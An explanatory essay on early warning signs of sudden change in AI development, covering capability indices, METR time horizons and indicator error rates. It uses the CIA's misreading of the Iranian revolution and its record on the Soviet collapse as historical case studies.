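# Warning signs of sudden change in AI development: company governance, national policy and capabilities

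## What is a discontinuity in AI development, and what counts as a warning sign?

Plans for artificial intelligence (AI) usually assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. A regulator drafting a rule assumes that AI companies will keep governing themselves roughly as they do now, that governments will keep to their stated policies, and that AI models will improve at roughly the pace of the last few years. Sometimes one of these assumptions fails abruptly. On 12 September 2026, four leaders of rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). In January 2025, on the first day of his new term, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023. And in November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI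 company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

People who study intelligence failures, revolutions and forecasting have long asked whether anyone could have seen similar changes coming in other fields, and from what signs. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this question comes from them.

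### Regimes and breaks

A regime is the settled pattern that observers plan around. A discontinuity, or break, is a change in a regime that is too large or too fast to predict from the recent past. A regime can include steady change. If models improve by the same amount every year, another year of that improvement is not a break, however impressive the new models are. Because discontinuity is a matter of degree, an observer has to say beforehand how far from the old pattern counts as a break.

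Discontinuities differ in shape. Suppose the best available model scores 2.0 on some scale of ability, and the top score has been rising by 0.5 a year.

- **A jump in level.** A new model takes the score to 2.5 overnight, after which growth resumes at 0.5 a year. A year's progress has arrived in a day. Every later score lies half a point above the old line, but the slope is what it was.
- **A change in growth rate.** The score stays at 2.0 on the day, but from then on it rises by 1.0 a year. After a month it stands at 2.08, where the old trend gives 2.04, and no existing test could tell the two apart. After three years it stands at 5.0 instead of 3.5.
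- **A change of rules.** A company has held back each of its last eight models for 30 days of outside testing. It announces that it will hold back the ninth for 90. The earlier figures (30, 30, 30 and so on) have no slope to extrapolate, and a longer run of them would not have helped.

A jump is easy to notice once somebody tests the new model, while a change in growth rate is nearly invisible at the start but matters more in the end. Most discontinuities in company governance and national policy are changes of rules, and the useful evidence for these lies outside the data series, in the views and incentives of the people who set the rules. It is also easy to declare a change of rules too soon. The September 2026 statements did not change any rules by themselves. Berkowitz remarked at the time that the executives still had to agree on what "slow" and oversight meant, and then follow through.

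### Two yardsticks for capability

To speak of a trend in capabilities at all, one needs a scale, and single tests make poor scales. Researchers call a standard test a benchmark, and most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years. A capability index gets round this by inferring a single score for each model from its results on many tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 results, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

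score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A fitting program then looks for the values that best reproduce all the results at once, with one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, pinned at difficulty 0 and slope 1 to anchor the scale. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 comes out at 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 at 2.65. Put those numbers back into the formula for WinoGrande and the predicted scores are 83% and 93%: more than two years of progress shrinks to ten percentage points on an easy test.

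The index is limited by its assumption that ability is one number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, the index lets researchers look for changes in the growth rate. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the record of leading models, the best break point fell in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a factor of 1.95. They had set the threshold for an acceleration at 2, so the change narrowly failed to count, which shows how much such a finding can depend on the choice of threshold.

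The other measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, not to how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed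 at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The figures are also rough. METR (2026) stressed that the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Such imprecise estimates can still show the trend over many years, but they make it much harder to tell whether the trend has changed recently. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the leading horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but recent growth might have been faster. By early March a new model was estimated at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the forecast was much too low.

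METR's November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks to its task set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and added in the same title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

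Naam (2026) raises a harsher objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 and 41 times too long. Naam also argues that the gap is widening. If so, some of the acceleration on the charts may be missing from real work. A constant gap would hardly matter for spotting breaks, because the charts would still show when growth speeds up.

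### Indicators and their error rates

An indicator is an observable event or measurement whose probability depends on whether a break is coming, so an alarming event that is just as likely in a quiet year is not an indicator. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry a few days before the September 2026 statements and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The order of events does not show whether his resignation was an indicator. That depends on how often researchers leave with a public warning and nothing follows.

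An indicator's hit rate is the share of breaks that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods that it wrongly flags. Both are needed to judge an indicator, because one that always signals a break would have a perfect hit rate. Analysts therefore divide the hit rate by the false alarm rate to get the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which an alarm should multiply the odds of a break. The starting odds depend on the base rate, which is how often breaks of that kind happen in a given period. If breaks are rare enough, most alarms will be false even from a good indicator.

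Lead time, the interval between a readable warning sign and the break it precedes, also matters. If Coxon's departure was a sign, it gave a few days' notice, which is enough time for a journalist to prepare a story but too little for a legislature to act.

A leading indicator changes before a break, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same measurement can lead one break and lag another. A published time horizon lags behind what a company can do in private, since METR needs at least one or two weeks to run its tests and publishes results only for models already released, but it may lead a change in government policy if officials react to it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains is how much AI is speeding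 up AI research. They add that companies can track this far better than outsiders can. Outsiders who are given access may not be free to share what they saw. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Warnings and forecasts

Strategic warning indicates that a kind of break has become possible or likely, but not when it will happen. Tactical warning indicates that a particular break is about to happen. People often have strategic warning without tactical warning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that progress up to 2030 might slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. This is a strategic warning that gives a possible mechanism but no specific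 date. Similarly, before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts saw the Communist build-up in South Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday.

A warning also differs from a forecast, which gives a probability or a date for a defined event. To warn is to claim that an event is likely enough, and would be harmful enough, to justify acting now. Two people who both forecast a 10% chance can disagree about whether to warn, because they disagree about how much harm a needless alarm would do. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official given only a forecast of 20% learns little about whether any given action would change the figure, and that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how probable they are. They propose setting triggers in advance, so that planners reopen any plan that assumes slow progress when, for example, AI systems can complete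 software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI has automated more than half of AI research.

Governments that set a trigger for action have to choose which mistake to risk, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Forecasters have an easier task because they can revise as often as they like. Days after METR's estimate for Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasters' expected date for an AI system that would make a company's human researchers dispensable to 2027. Until then, the most bullish of them had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But METR's estimate was imprecise, and its evaluators would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

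### Who is surprised?

A discontinuity is a change in a regime, whereas surprise depends on the observer, so either can occur without the other. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper published in May 2026 (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), defines a strategic technological surprise as a technology-related development that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates "core planning assumptions", alters a strategic domain, and so requires a major response. Under this definition, the development must surprise a decision-maker responsible for policy in the area, not just the public or some experts.

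Their main example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but it did not shock most AI researchers. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the paper, signs had appeared in Chinese academic papers, patents and commercial activity months before the release, so only people who read that material had advance warning. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise on a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers and on an assumption that more advanced hardware is always the answer. They also list reasons why a decision-maker may be caught out despite a warning: the warning came too early, the event seemed improbable, other business was more urgent, or the message did not suit the listener's agenda.

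As they acknowledge, if a surprise is strategic only when it warrants a major response, then whether it qualifies depends partly on the policymakers who decide what to respond to. A government could avoid having any strategic surprises on its record by not responding to them. For judging indicators, it is safer to define a break by what happened to the regime and to ask separately who expected it. Under that definition, a break need not surprise anyone who was paying attention. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so six months later. A surprise can also occur without a break. American analysts judged in 2002 that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, and the surprise came after the invasion, when none were found.

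### What political upheavals can teach

AI development has had few discontinuities so far, and all of them are recent. Political upheavals are an obvious source of a longer record of attempts to foresee sudden change. The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 and the Soviet collapse of 1991 are both well documented. They are instructive because foreign governments were watching both countries closely, and most of the people watching were still surprised.

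In one respect, these cases are closer to AI than the classic surprise attacks are. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that military surprises have a perpetrator who intends them, whereas a technology can disrupt a society without anyone meaning it to. No one set a date for the Iranian revolution and kept it secret, and the growth rate of AI capabilities could also change without anyone planning it. Decisions by companies and presidents fall somewhere in between, because someone makes them and may well keep them quiet beforehand.

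The comparison has other weaknesses. There are few cases, and writers return to these ones because they were surprises. This sample can suggest which signs came before an upheaval, but it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate because it leaves out countries where the government survived. States also differ from firms and technologies. A revolution depends on what millions of people are privately willing to do, while a handful of executives can rewrite a company's safety policy in an afternoon. Test scores differ too, because researchers can run last year's model through a new test but can't rerun the events of 1978.

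The old cases are therefore better evidence about how observers behave than about which signs to watch for. An analyst in 2026 has to decide how to interpret ambiguous reports and whether to take them to a superior, just as an analyst in 1978 did. But a strike in the Iranian oilfields has no obvious counterpart in a benchmark score, so the hit rate and false alarm rate of any proposed AI indicator have to be estimated from AI's own short record.

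## Why did American analysts miss the Iranian revolution?

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi had been Shah of Iran since 1941, and in the 1970s the US government treated him as one of its two main allies in the Persian Gulf. The Shah left the country on 16 January 1979, after a year of mass protest. Within a month Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a Shia cleric who had lived in exile since 1964, had formed a government. The historian Ray Takeyh quotes Stansfield Turner, director of the CIA at the time, admitting that the agency had not forecast that a 78-year-old cleric would unite the Shah's opponents.

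Devlin and Jervis (1979) investigated the failure for the CIA in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977*, which the agency declassified in 2010. Robert Jervis, a political scientist consulting for the agency, wrote most of the study, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. John Devlin had a personal stake in the findings and accepts some of the blame for a weak 1977 paper. Devlin and Jervis read only what had reached the CIA's analysts between mid-1977 and early November 1978, to assess what those analysts might reasonably have concluded at the time.

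### From confidence to alarm

In November 1977, when the Shah visited Washington, the analysts wrote that he faced no serious domestic threat and had an excellent chance of ruling well into the next decade. The unrest that brought him down began two months later, when police in the holy city of Qom fired into a crowd. Shia Muslims commemorate the dead on the fortieth day, and the commemorations became new demonstrations, with more deaths, first in Tabriz on 18 February and then in many other towns. After a quiet June, the unrest resumed in late July. In August a cinema fire in Abadan killed some 400 people, and many Iranians blamed the government.

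That same month the CIA issued a study of how an orderly succession to the Shah might unfold. Its preface stated that Iran "is not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". The writers had finished the study in early summer and had not meant it as a comment on the riots, but Devlin and Jervis found no sign that anyone asked whether it should still be published.

At the end of August the Shah appointed a new prime minister, Jafar Sharif-Emami, to win over the clergy. On 6 September a draft National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, gave the riots only a small chance of growing out of control. Two days later the government imposed martial law in Tehran and 11 other cities, and troops in the capital killed some 300 protesters. On 12 September the State Department's intelligence bureau asked for a paper on the Shah's immediate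 prospects. The CIA took a week to agree, and the State Department took ten more days to write it. By then the streets were calmer. The paper concluded that the Shah no longer seemed to be in immediate danger, but questioned whether he could last another 18 to 24 months. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought in September that he would probably stay in power for ten more years, according to Open Briefing.

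In October strikes spread to the oilfields, and by the end of the month oil output had dropped to a quarter of its normal level. Talks with moderate clerics failed, and on 6 November the Shah appointed a military government. On 9 November the CIA wrote that he had waited too long to act and had thrown away much of what had once been a good chance to save his dynasty. Until mid-October almost everyone in Washington had expected the Shah to survive. About three weeks later, in early November, almost everyone there thought he was in very serious trouble, and he left Iran about ten weeks after that.

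### "He will use force if he has to"

Much of the analysts' confidence came from their belief that the Shah would crack down if matters became really serious. The belief was reasonable, because he had crushed religious protests in 1963, his men had broken up a dissidents' meeting as recently as November 1977, and his army was large and loyal. Journalists and some of his enemies believed it too.

Almost no evidence could count in time against the belief that the Shah would use force when he had to. If he held his fire in March, he might have lost the will to shoot, or he might be waiting until the crisis was more serious. His restraint was about equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it should barely have changed the odds that he was willing to shoot. The same was true in May and August. Only a crisis grave enough to require force could show which explanation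 was right, and by then the monarchy might be past saving.

The analysts, however, took the Shah's restraint as evidence of calm. They reasoned that he would clamp down if the situation were serious, and they concluded from his inaction that it was not. But his restraint may have been encouraging his opponents.

No one said how much disorder would bring out the troops, either. In December 1977, when the problem was student protest, the US embassy in Tehran was sure that the authorities would restore order by force if the protests continued. It said much the same on 17 August 1978, after seven months of riots in many cities. If the embassy or the analysts had named a threshold the first time, the unrest would have passed it, and someone would have had to explain why the army had not been sent in.

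There was some evidence about whether the Shah was willing, and not just able, to use force. In the spring he let his agents attack dissident leaders, then called them off although the unrest continued. In September his generals had to persuade him to impose martial law. He kept saying that he was committed to liberalisation, and the US government was pressing him hard to avoid repression. The analysts knew about this pressure, and they knew the Shah believed the US was behind everything that happened in Iran. He might well have taken the advice as a hint that the US would abandon him if he opened fire. But the analysts wrote about American policy only when a report described his reaction to it.

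*The View from Somewhere*, a paper published by Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, attributes the failure mainly to a convention that intelligence officers should leave their own government's influence out of their estimates. It argues that estimates that included American influence could have warned Washington of decision points while it still had leverage. Devlin and Jervis give American pressure less weight, treating it as one of several clues that the Shah might not order his troops to shoot. They concede that he had ignored American advice about his domestic affairs before.

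The analysts finally changed their minds largely because of the strikes, since soldiers who can scatter a crowd cannot make oil workers produce oil. Others were persuaded when the Shah gave in to nearly all the strikers' economic demands.

### "The opposition will split"

The analysts also expected the Shah's opponents to split. Khomeini wanted to abolish the monarchy, but Ayatollah Shariatmadari, the leading moderate among the clerics inside Iran, seemed willing to keep a Shah with reduced powers. The embassy thought that many other clerics would settle for more public recognition of religion and a more sympathetic application of the existing laws. Like the belief about force, this belief was hard to disprove, because a united coalition could still split later. But it too had some basis, since the moderates did negotiate in October, and Devlin and Jervis admit that even in hindsight they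 cannot tell how close the opposition came to splitting.

The reports were fairly encouraging about what the moderates wanted, but much less encouraging about what they could risk doing. Shia clerics have no formal hierarchy and owe their standing to their followers, so a cleric who compromises may lose his following. The embassy explained this in its cable of 17 August and added that the moderates did not feel able to oppose Khomeini openly. In October an official of SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, said that the moderates' followers would desert them if they made a deal that Khomeini condemned. The analysts left the August cable out of their published work. They summarised some of the later reports and never disputed them, but they did not explain how a deal could be possible if those reports were true.

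In the same cable, the embassy came close to making a testable prediction when it suggested that a new prime minister, a few new ministers and a serious campaign against corruption might bring the moderates into the political process. Within weeks Sharif-Emami had gone far beyond that, closing casinos, restoring the Muslim calendar, and allowing new parties and free debate in parliament, but the moderates asked for more. Nobody in Washington or Tehran went back to the August cable and noticed that the prediction had failed.

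The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile. Shooting protesters would probably unite the opposition, while each week spent waiting for it to split made the unrest harder to put down. An analyst could still hold both by assuming that the Shah would try conciliation first and use force if it failed, but this sequence would work only if the failure became obvious before he had lost too much power or nerve.

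### How the analysts worked

The analysts did not examine either belief closely, partly because of what they had to write. They wrote mainly for the National Intelligence Daily, a classified newspaper for senior officials, in which each political item had to be tied to a recent report. Most items were short, and the analysts could not assume that readers had followed the story, so they rarely built on what they had written before. Even a long article of 14 September on the Shah's prospects had only three paragraphs on his mood, four on the army and five on the opposition, each two or three sentences long. Several items that month implied that his approach to the moderates would fail. An official reading them together might have seen this, but they appeared one at a time and the analysts did not state it explicitly.

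Between September 1977 and October 1978, the CIA's analysts wrote 23 periodical articles and eight memoranda on Iranian domestic politics. Devlin and Jervis thought only two of these longer papers developed evidence and arguments on the central issues, and one of the two did not appear until 20 October 1978. No one wrote a paper in this period mainly about whether the Shah could be overthrown. The analysts seldom gave the evidence for a judgement or mentioned a rival interpretation, so a reader who already thought the Shah was weak would have learned that the CIA disagreed, but not why.

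The agencies also spent most of 1978 working on the National Intelligence Estimate, largely revising its wording. In July the drafters described the Shah as supported "sometimes without great enthusiasm by all significant elements" of the power structure. By September they had changed "sometimes" to "often" and "all" to "most". The drafters did not examine who these supporters were or what they would risk for the Shah.

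There were few analysts, and they usually deferred to the most senior one. They had no contact with the staff of the National Security Council and seldom spoke to Henry Precht, the State Department's country director for Iran, who was probably the most pessimistic official in the government. Their telephone calls to the department usually went over unsecured lines, so they had to be careful what they said. In October the CIA's national intelligence officer for the region, who was new to the job, became pessimistic too. He lost faith in the analysts' political judgement and stopped arguing with them, so they no longer heard his criticism and he didn't benefit from their knowledge.

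American officials received little information about anyone outside the elite. They gave Iranian politics a low priority because the country seemed stable, and the lack of reporting gave them no reason to doubt its stability. No one interviewed any rank-and-file protesters, and reports did not indicate whether 10,000 or 100,000 people had marched. The embassy attributed the Qom demonstration first to the anniversary of a land reform and then to that of a ban on the veil. American officials in Iran took over two weeks to report the real cause, a newspaper attack on Khomeini, which *The Washington Post* had correctly identified on 11 January. According to an internal CIA memorandum, long-standing ties with SAVAK had heavily influenced American views. SAVAK was the Shah's own police force, and so a poor source on how much Iranians hated him. Devlin and Jervis found the word "hate" only once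 in all the official documents, in a report that Shariatmadari hated Khomeini.

### Which signs should they have read?

Some evidence still reached the analysts. The table lists the main signs and how Devlin and Jervis thought the analysts should have interpreted them.

| Sign | What reached Washington | Devlin and Jervis's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The Shah's state of mind | From May 1978 visitors found him listless, frightened or indecisive | The CIA should have raised a warning flag, even without knowing the cause |
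| Protesters' willingness to die | Unarmed crowds kept returning after troops had fired on them | Observers should have recognised the strength of feeling much earlier |
| The moderates' dependence on Khomeini | Scattered reports from the spring, then the cable of 17 August | Analysts did not need hindsight to see that this was crucial |
| Weak public support | Pro-government rallies fell flat, and bazaars closed repeatedly | Analysts could have gathered these reports and studied them together |
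| Wavering over force | The Shah swung between repression and concession | This stands out only in retrospect, but was worth noting because so little else could test the belief |
| Khomeini's wide appeal | Secular students backed him, and slogans attacked the "American Shah" | Analysts could fairly have rejected this reading, but should have presented it as an alternative |

The crowds are the strongest item in the table. In most countries, one or two massacres end large unarmed demonstrations. Devlin and Jervis could not think of another case in which so many people repeatedly went back, knowing that soldiers might kill them. Their return was a good indicator because it would have been very unlikely in a country whose people broadly accepted their ruler. Yet the analysts became used to it after the first few incidents.

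The Shah's gloom is harder to assess. He had lymphoma, and his medication may have made him apathetic, according to the Israel State Archives' *Ayatollah Ruholla Khomeini's rise to power in Iran*. But the British and American ambassadors thought his mood improved in September and October, while his position was getting worse. Many other rulers must also have gone through a gloomy few months and stayed in power.

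### Three standards of failure, and the remedies

Whether this was an intelligence failure depends on the standard. The CIA obviously failed if failure means not anticipating what happened. It also failed if failure means overlooking evidence, already in its files by the summer of 1978, that the Shah was in serious trouble. A more demanding test is whether the analysts misread that evidence in ways the officials they served could fairly expect them to avoid. Devlin and Jervis say this question has no short answer. Given what the analysts believed and how little they knew, they could hardly have seen how dangerous the situation was much before September, but better methods would have improved their chances of seeing it before November. If so, better analysis could have revealed the danger about two months earlier at most.

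Jervis returned to the case in *Why Intelligence Fails*, which compares it with the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. He concluded that in both cases better work would have made the judgements less certain but not fundamentally different. He also blamed the analysts for being unaware of what shaped their judgements, and their organisation for not looking for weak points in those judgements.

The 1979 study's first remedy is for analysts to make explicit predictions by writing down what they would not expect to see if their view were correct, such as a march above a certain size or the army tolerating a certain level of disorder. A failed prediction does not necessarily mean the view is wrong, but it should prompt them to re-examine it. Written predictions matter most when change is slow. The Iranian unrest built up over a year, so analysts compared each riot with the last one and found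 it unremarkable. Devlin and Jervis imagine an analyst who fell into a coma in the autumn of 1977 and woke up the following summer, amazed at what the opposition had achieved. Written predictions can have the same effect, because they let analysts compare events with what they expected a year earlier.

They also want analysts to set out alternative explanations, with the evidence for and against each, and to submit their work to something like academic peer review, including by generalists and outside experts. They acknowledge that much of this effort will change nothing, because the dominant view is usually right, or at least closer to the truth than most of the alternatives. They add that analysts will not make the effort unless their managers reward them for it, and that they would have to spend less time on daily reporting.

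The CIA's director had created a new post, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, largely in response to congressional criticism. The House Intelligence Committee's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978* called the new procedures promising but said that the post alone did not address all of the committee's concerns.

None of these remedies came with evidence that it works. Devlin and Jervis themselves point out that agencies hold postmortems when they have missed a danger, but rarely when they have raised a false alarm or been right. Until someone compares all three kinds of case, nobody can say whether analysts who write down their predictions do better than those who don't.

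### Could anyone have known?

Even the two months may be optimistic. The sociologist Charles Kurzman argued in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004) that no one could have predicted the revolution, because Iranians based their decision to join on whether they thought others would, and those guesses kept changing. This is a stronger claim than preference falsification, in which people know what they think but hide it. If Kurzman is right, even a perfect opinion survey in the spring of 1978 would not have predicted the revolution, because many of the people who later marched did not yet know they would. Devlin and Jervis come close to this view when they say that people often do not know how far they are willing to go. They also call the revolution unprecedented, because they knew of no other recent case in which a mass uprising had overthrown an entrenched government whose security forces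 were still large, united and loyal.

The historian Martin Kramer reaches a similar conclusion in *Seven Black Swans in the Middle East* (2019), based on seven surprises between 1973 and 2011. He argues that warning signs always exist but are never convincing enough to overturn long-held assumptions, and that it is naive to think anyone can predict such events. His list cannot support so general a claim because it leaves out any upheaval that experts did foresee. Kurzman's argument is better, but it only rules out confident forecasts of a revolution and does not justify confidently dismissing the possibility. An analyst who knows that the outcome depends on something as unstable as people's guesses about each other has good reason not to write that the chance of losing control is small.

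Some people seem to have foreseen the revolution. *Forecasting a Hurricane* (2013), by the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, compares the American failure with what he considers an Israeli success. He attributes the difference mainly to the Israeli representatives' close knowledge of Iran's language, history and culture and to their ability to talk to local people, which the Americans "completely lacked". In June 1978 Uri Lubrani, the head of the Israeli mission in Tehran, reported that the Shah's decline was irreversible and would end in his fall. According to The New Arab's *BBC report* (2021), a British official inquiry came to a similar view of the Israelis and found that the mission had been urging its government since early 1974 to rely less on Iranian oil. The Israelis discussed whether to alert Washington but did not do so.

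Lubrani's assessment was impressive as strategic warning, but it did not forecast the revolution that took place. He gave the Shah about five years, an estimate he said rested on no objective data, and the Shah lasted seven months. He could not say who would take over and, like most observers, thought a military coup likely. According to the Israel State Archives, Israel's representatives in Iran sent home no reports on Khomeini from his exile in 1964 until 1978. Bar (2025) writes in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* that Israeli intelligence, like the American, British and French services, was unaware of how much influence the opposition had with the public.

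Bar-Joseph's explanation also fits the American record only in part. The CIA's senior political analyst on Iran knew its language and culture extremely well and had asked for years for more reporting on religion, but he lacked information from ordinary Iranians. The American record supports Bar-Joseph on that last point, because the US consuls, who dealt with a wider range of people than the embassy did, were generally more pessimistic. After the Tabriz riots of February 1978, the consul there warned that the forces now released would not be easy to contain, but the embassy disagreed.

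Contact with local people was not enough to make someone a reliable forecaster, though. Lubrani, relying on the same "gut feeling" as in 1978, spent decades predicting the fall of the Islamic Republic. He died in 2018, and the republic was still in place when Kramer (2026) looked back on his career that April in *He Dreamed of Regime Change*. American analysts had also wrongly doubted the Shah before, in formal estimates from the late 1950s and early 1960s that said he probably could not survive. Devlin and Jervis suspect that many of those who were right about him in 1978 had also expected him to fall earlier, when he did not.

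## Was the Soviet collapse foreseen?

The CIA's record on the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist on 31 December 1991, is still in dispute, whereas few people defend its record on Iran. The most prominent critic was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, who wrote that the agency had been wrong about the major political and economic questions for a quarter of a century. In January 1995 he introduced a bill to abolish the agency. That autumn Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson replied in *The CIA Vindicated* (1995), citing newly declassified papers, that American intelligence had predicted the collapse. Douglas MacEachin's more cautious defence, *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* (1996), argued that the agency had reported the decline that led to the break-up, but conceded that it had not forecast the break-up as inevitable.

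Moynihan relied heavily on one passage by Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director during the Iranian revolution. Turner wrote in 1991 that he had never heard the agencies suggest that many Soviets recognised a growing, systemic economic problem. Bruce Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, found that Moynihan repeated the passage for more than a decade, and could not find him quoting any intelligence paper. Turner's memory is also hard to reconcile with his testimony to a congressional committee in June 1979 that a continued decline in Soviet growth was inevitable through most of the 1980s. According to MacEachin, the CIA also stated at each of Turner's annual hearings that Soviet leaders knew about the problem.

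The defence needs checking too. Berkowitz began his career at the CIA, and MacEachin ran its Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989. Both chose their quotations after the collapse, from a very large body of papers. Berkowitz writes that by the spring of 1989 the intelligence agencies thought the Soviet situation essentially irretrievable. He attributes a line about an "attempted coup" to the 1989 National Intelligence Estimate, but it appears in *Gorbachev's Domestic Gambles and Instability in the USSR*, which the CIA issued on its own in September. The agencies' joint estimate that November was much more hopeful.

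The two sides are also arguing about different things, because "the Soviet collapse" can mean economic decline, a political crisis, the end of the union or the date it ended. The agencies forecast some of these better than others.

### Economic decline: warned

*Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Marc Trachtenberg, 2018) examines what CIA and university economists wrote between the mid-1960s and about 1985. Moynihan accused the CIA of expecting the Soviet economy to catch up with America's, and the agency did expect this in the late 1950s. Its director, Allen Dulles, told Congress in 1959 that the gap could be dangerously narrow by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9% a year. But in January 1964 the agency reported that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5% in the previous two years, and in 1966 its leading expert on the subject called the slowdown "a well-known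 story".

Estimates of Soviet growth kept falling. Berkowitz and Richelson quote figures from 1985 that show average growth of 5.3% a year in the late 1960s, 3.7% in the early 1970s and 2.6% in the late 1970s. The CIA had explained in July 1977 that growth was slowing because the Soviet economy relied on adding ever more labour and capital, which no longer produced large gains.

The CIA was worse at measuring the size of the Soviet economy. In 1984 it put Soviet output at 55% of America's, down from 58% in 1975. Moynihan said such figures were about three times too high. Trachtenberg thinks they were probably too high, but finds little evidence for an error that large. Berkowitz concedes that growth was close to zero in the early 1980s, when the CIA put it at about 2% a year. The agency's *World Factbook* for 1987 gave East Germany a slightly higher output per head than West Germany. MacEachin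 explains that this happened because two analysts had converted their figures into dollars by different methods.

None of this was strong evidence about whether the state would survive. In the CIA's *At Cold War's End* (1999), agency historian Benjamin Fischer cites a former Soviet economist's observation that poor economic performance is common around the world, but political systems rarely collapse in peacetime. Stagnation therefore has a low likelihood ratio as a sign of collapse. When Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, the economy was stagnant but not in crisis, and most observers expected it to get by for another decade or two. According to Fischer, most experts now think that Gorbachev's reforms caused the economy to collapse.

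### Political crisis: warned, but only from 1989

In November 1985 US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union's troubles would not challenge the Kremlin's political control over the next five years. Berkowitz and Richelson defend this forecast by pointing out that the union fell just after that period ended. The defence is weak, because the forecast also covered "the foreseeable future" and because the Communist Party lost its legal monopoly of power in March 1990, within the five years.

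By late 1988 the CIA had written about resistance to Gorbachev's reforms and unrest among national minorities. But MacEachin, who later wrote a defence of the agency, told Congress that it had never really looked at the Soviet Union as a country where pressure for political transformation might be building. He added that he could not have published such a study if one had existed, because "people would have been calling for my head". His testimony, which Fischer reprints, is some of the strongest evidence against the agency.

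The warnings became much clearer in 1989. In April the CIA called the Soviet Union less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges of the 1930s. In September its Office of Soviet Analysis wrote that Gorbachev's long-term chances of overcoming his dilemmas were "doubtful at best". It also predicted that strikes or ethnic conflict would create strong pressure for a crackdown, perhaps within six months. Four months later Soviet troops moved into Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, after ethnic riots.

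Most of the other agencies were not persuaded. In the joint estimate of November 1989, the month the Berlin Wall opened, they expected the turmoil to remain manageable for the next two years. John Helgerson, the CIA's head of analysis, dissented, arguing that there was a significant chance Gorbachev would gradually lose control. The other agencies came to agree a year later, when the agencies jointly wrote that the old communist order was "in its death throes".

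The White House's lead time therefore depends on which papers one counts. Hardliners, the senior officials who opposed Gorbachev's reforms, tried to seize power in August 1991. White House officials who read the CIA's own papers had nearly two years' notice that Gorbachev might lose control, while those who trusted only what all the agencies had agreed on had nine months.

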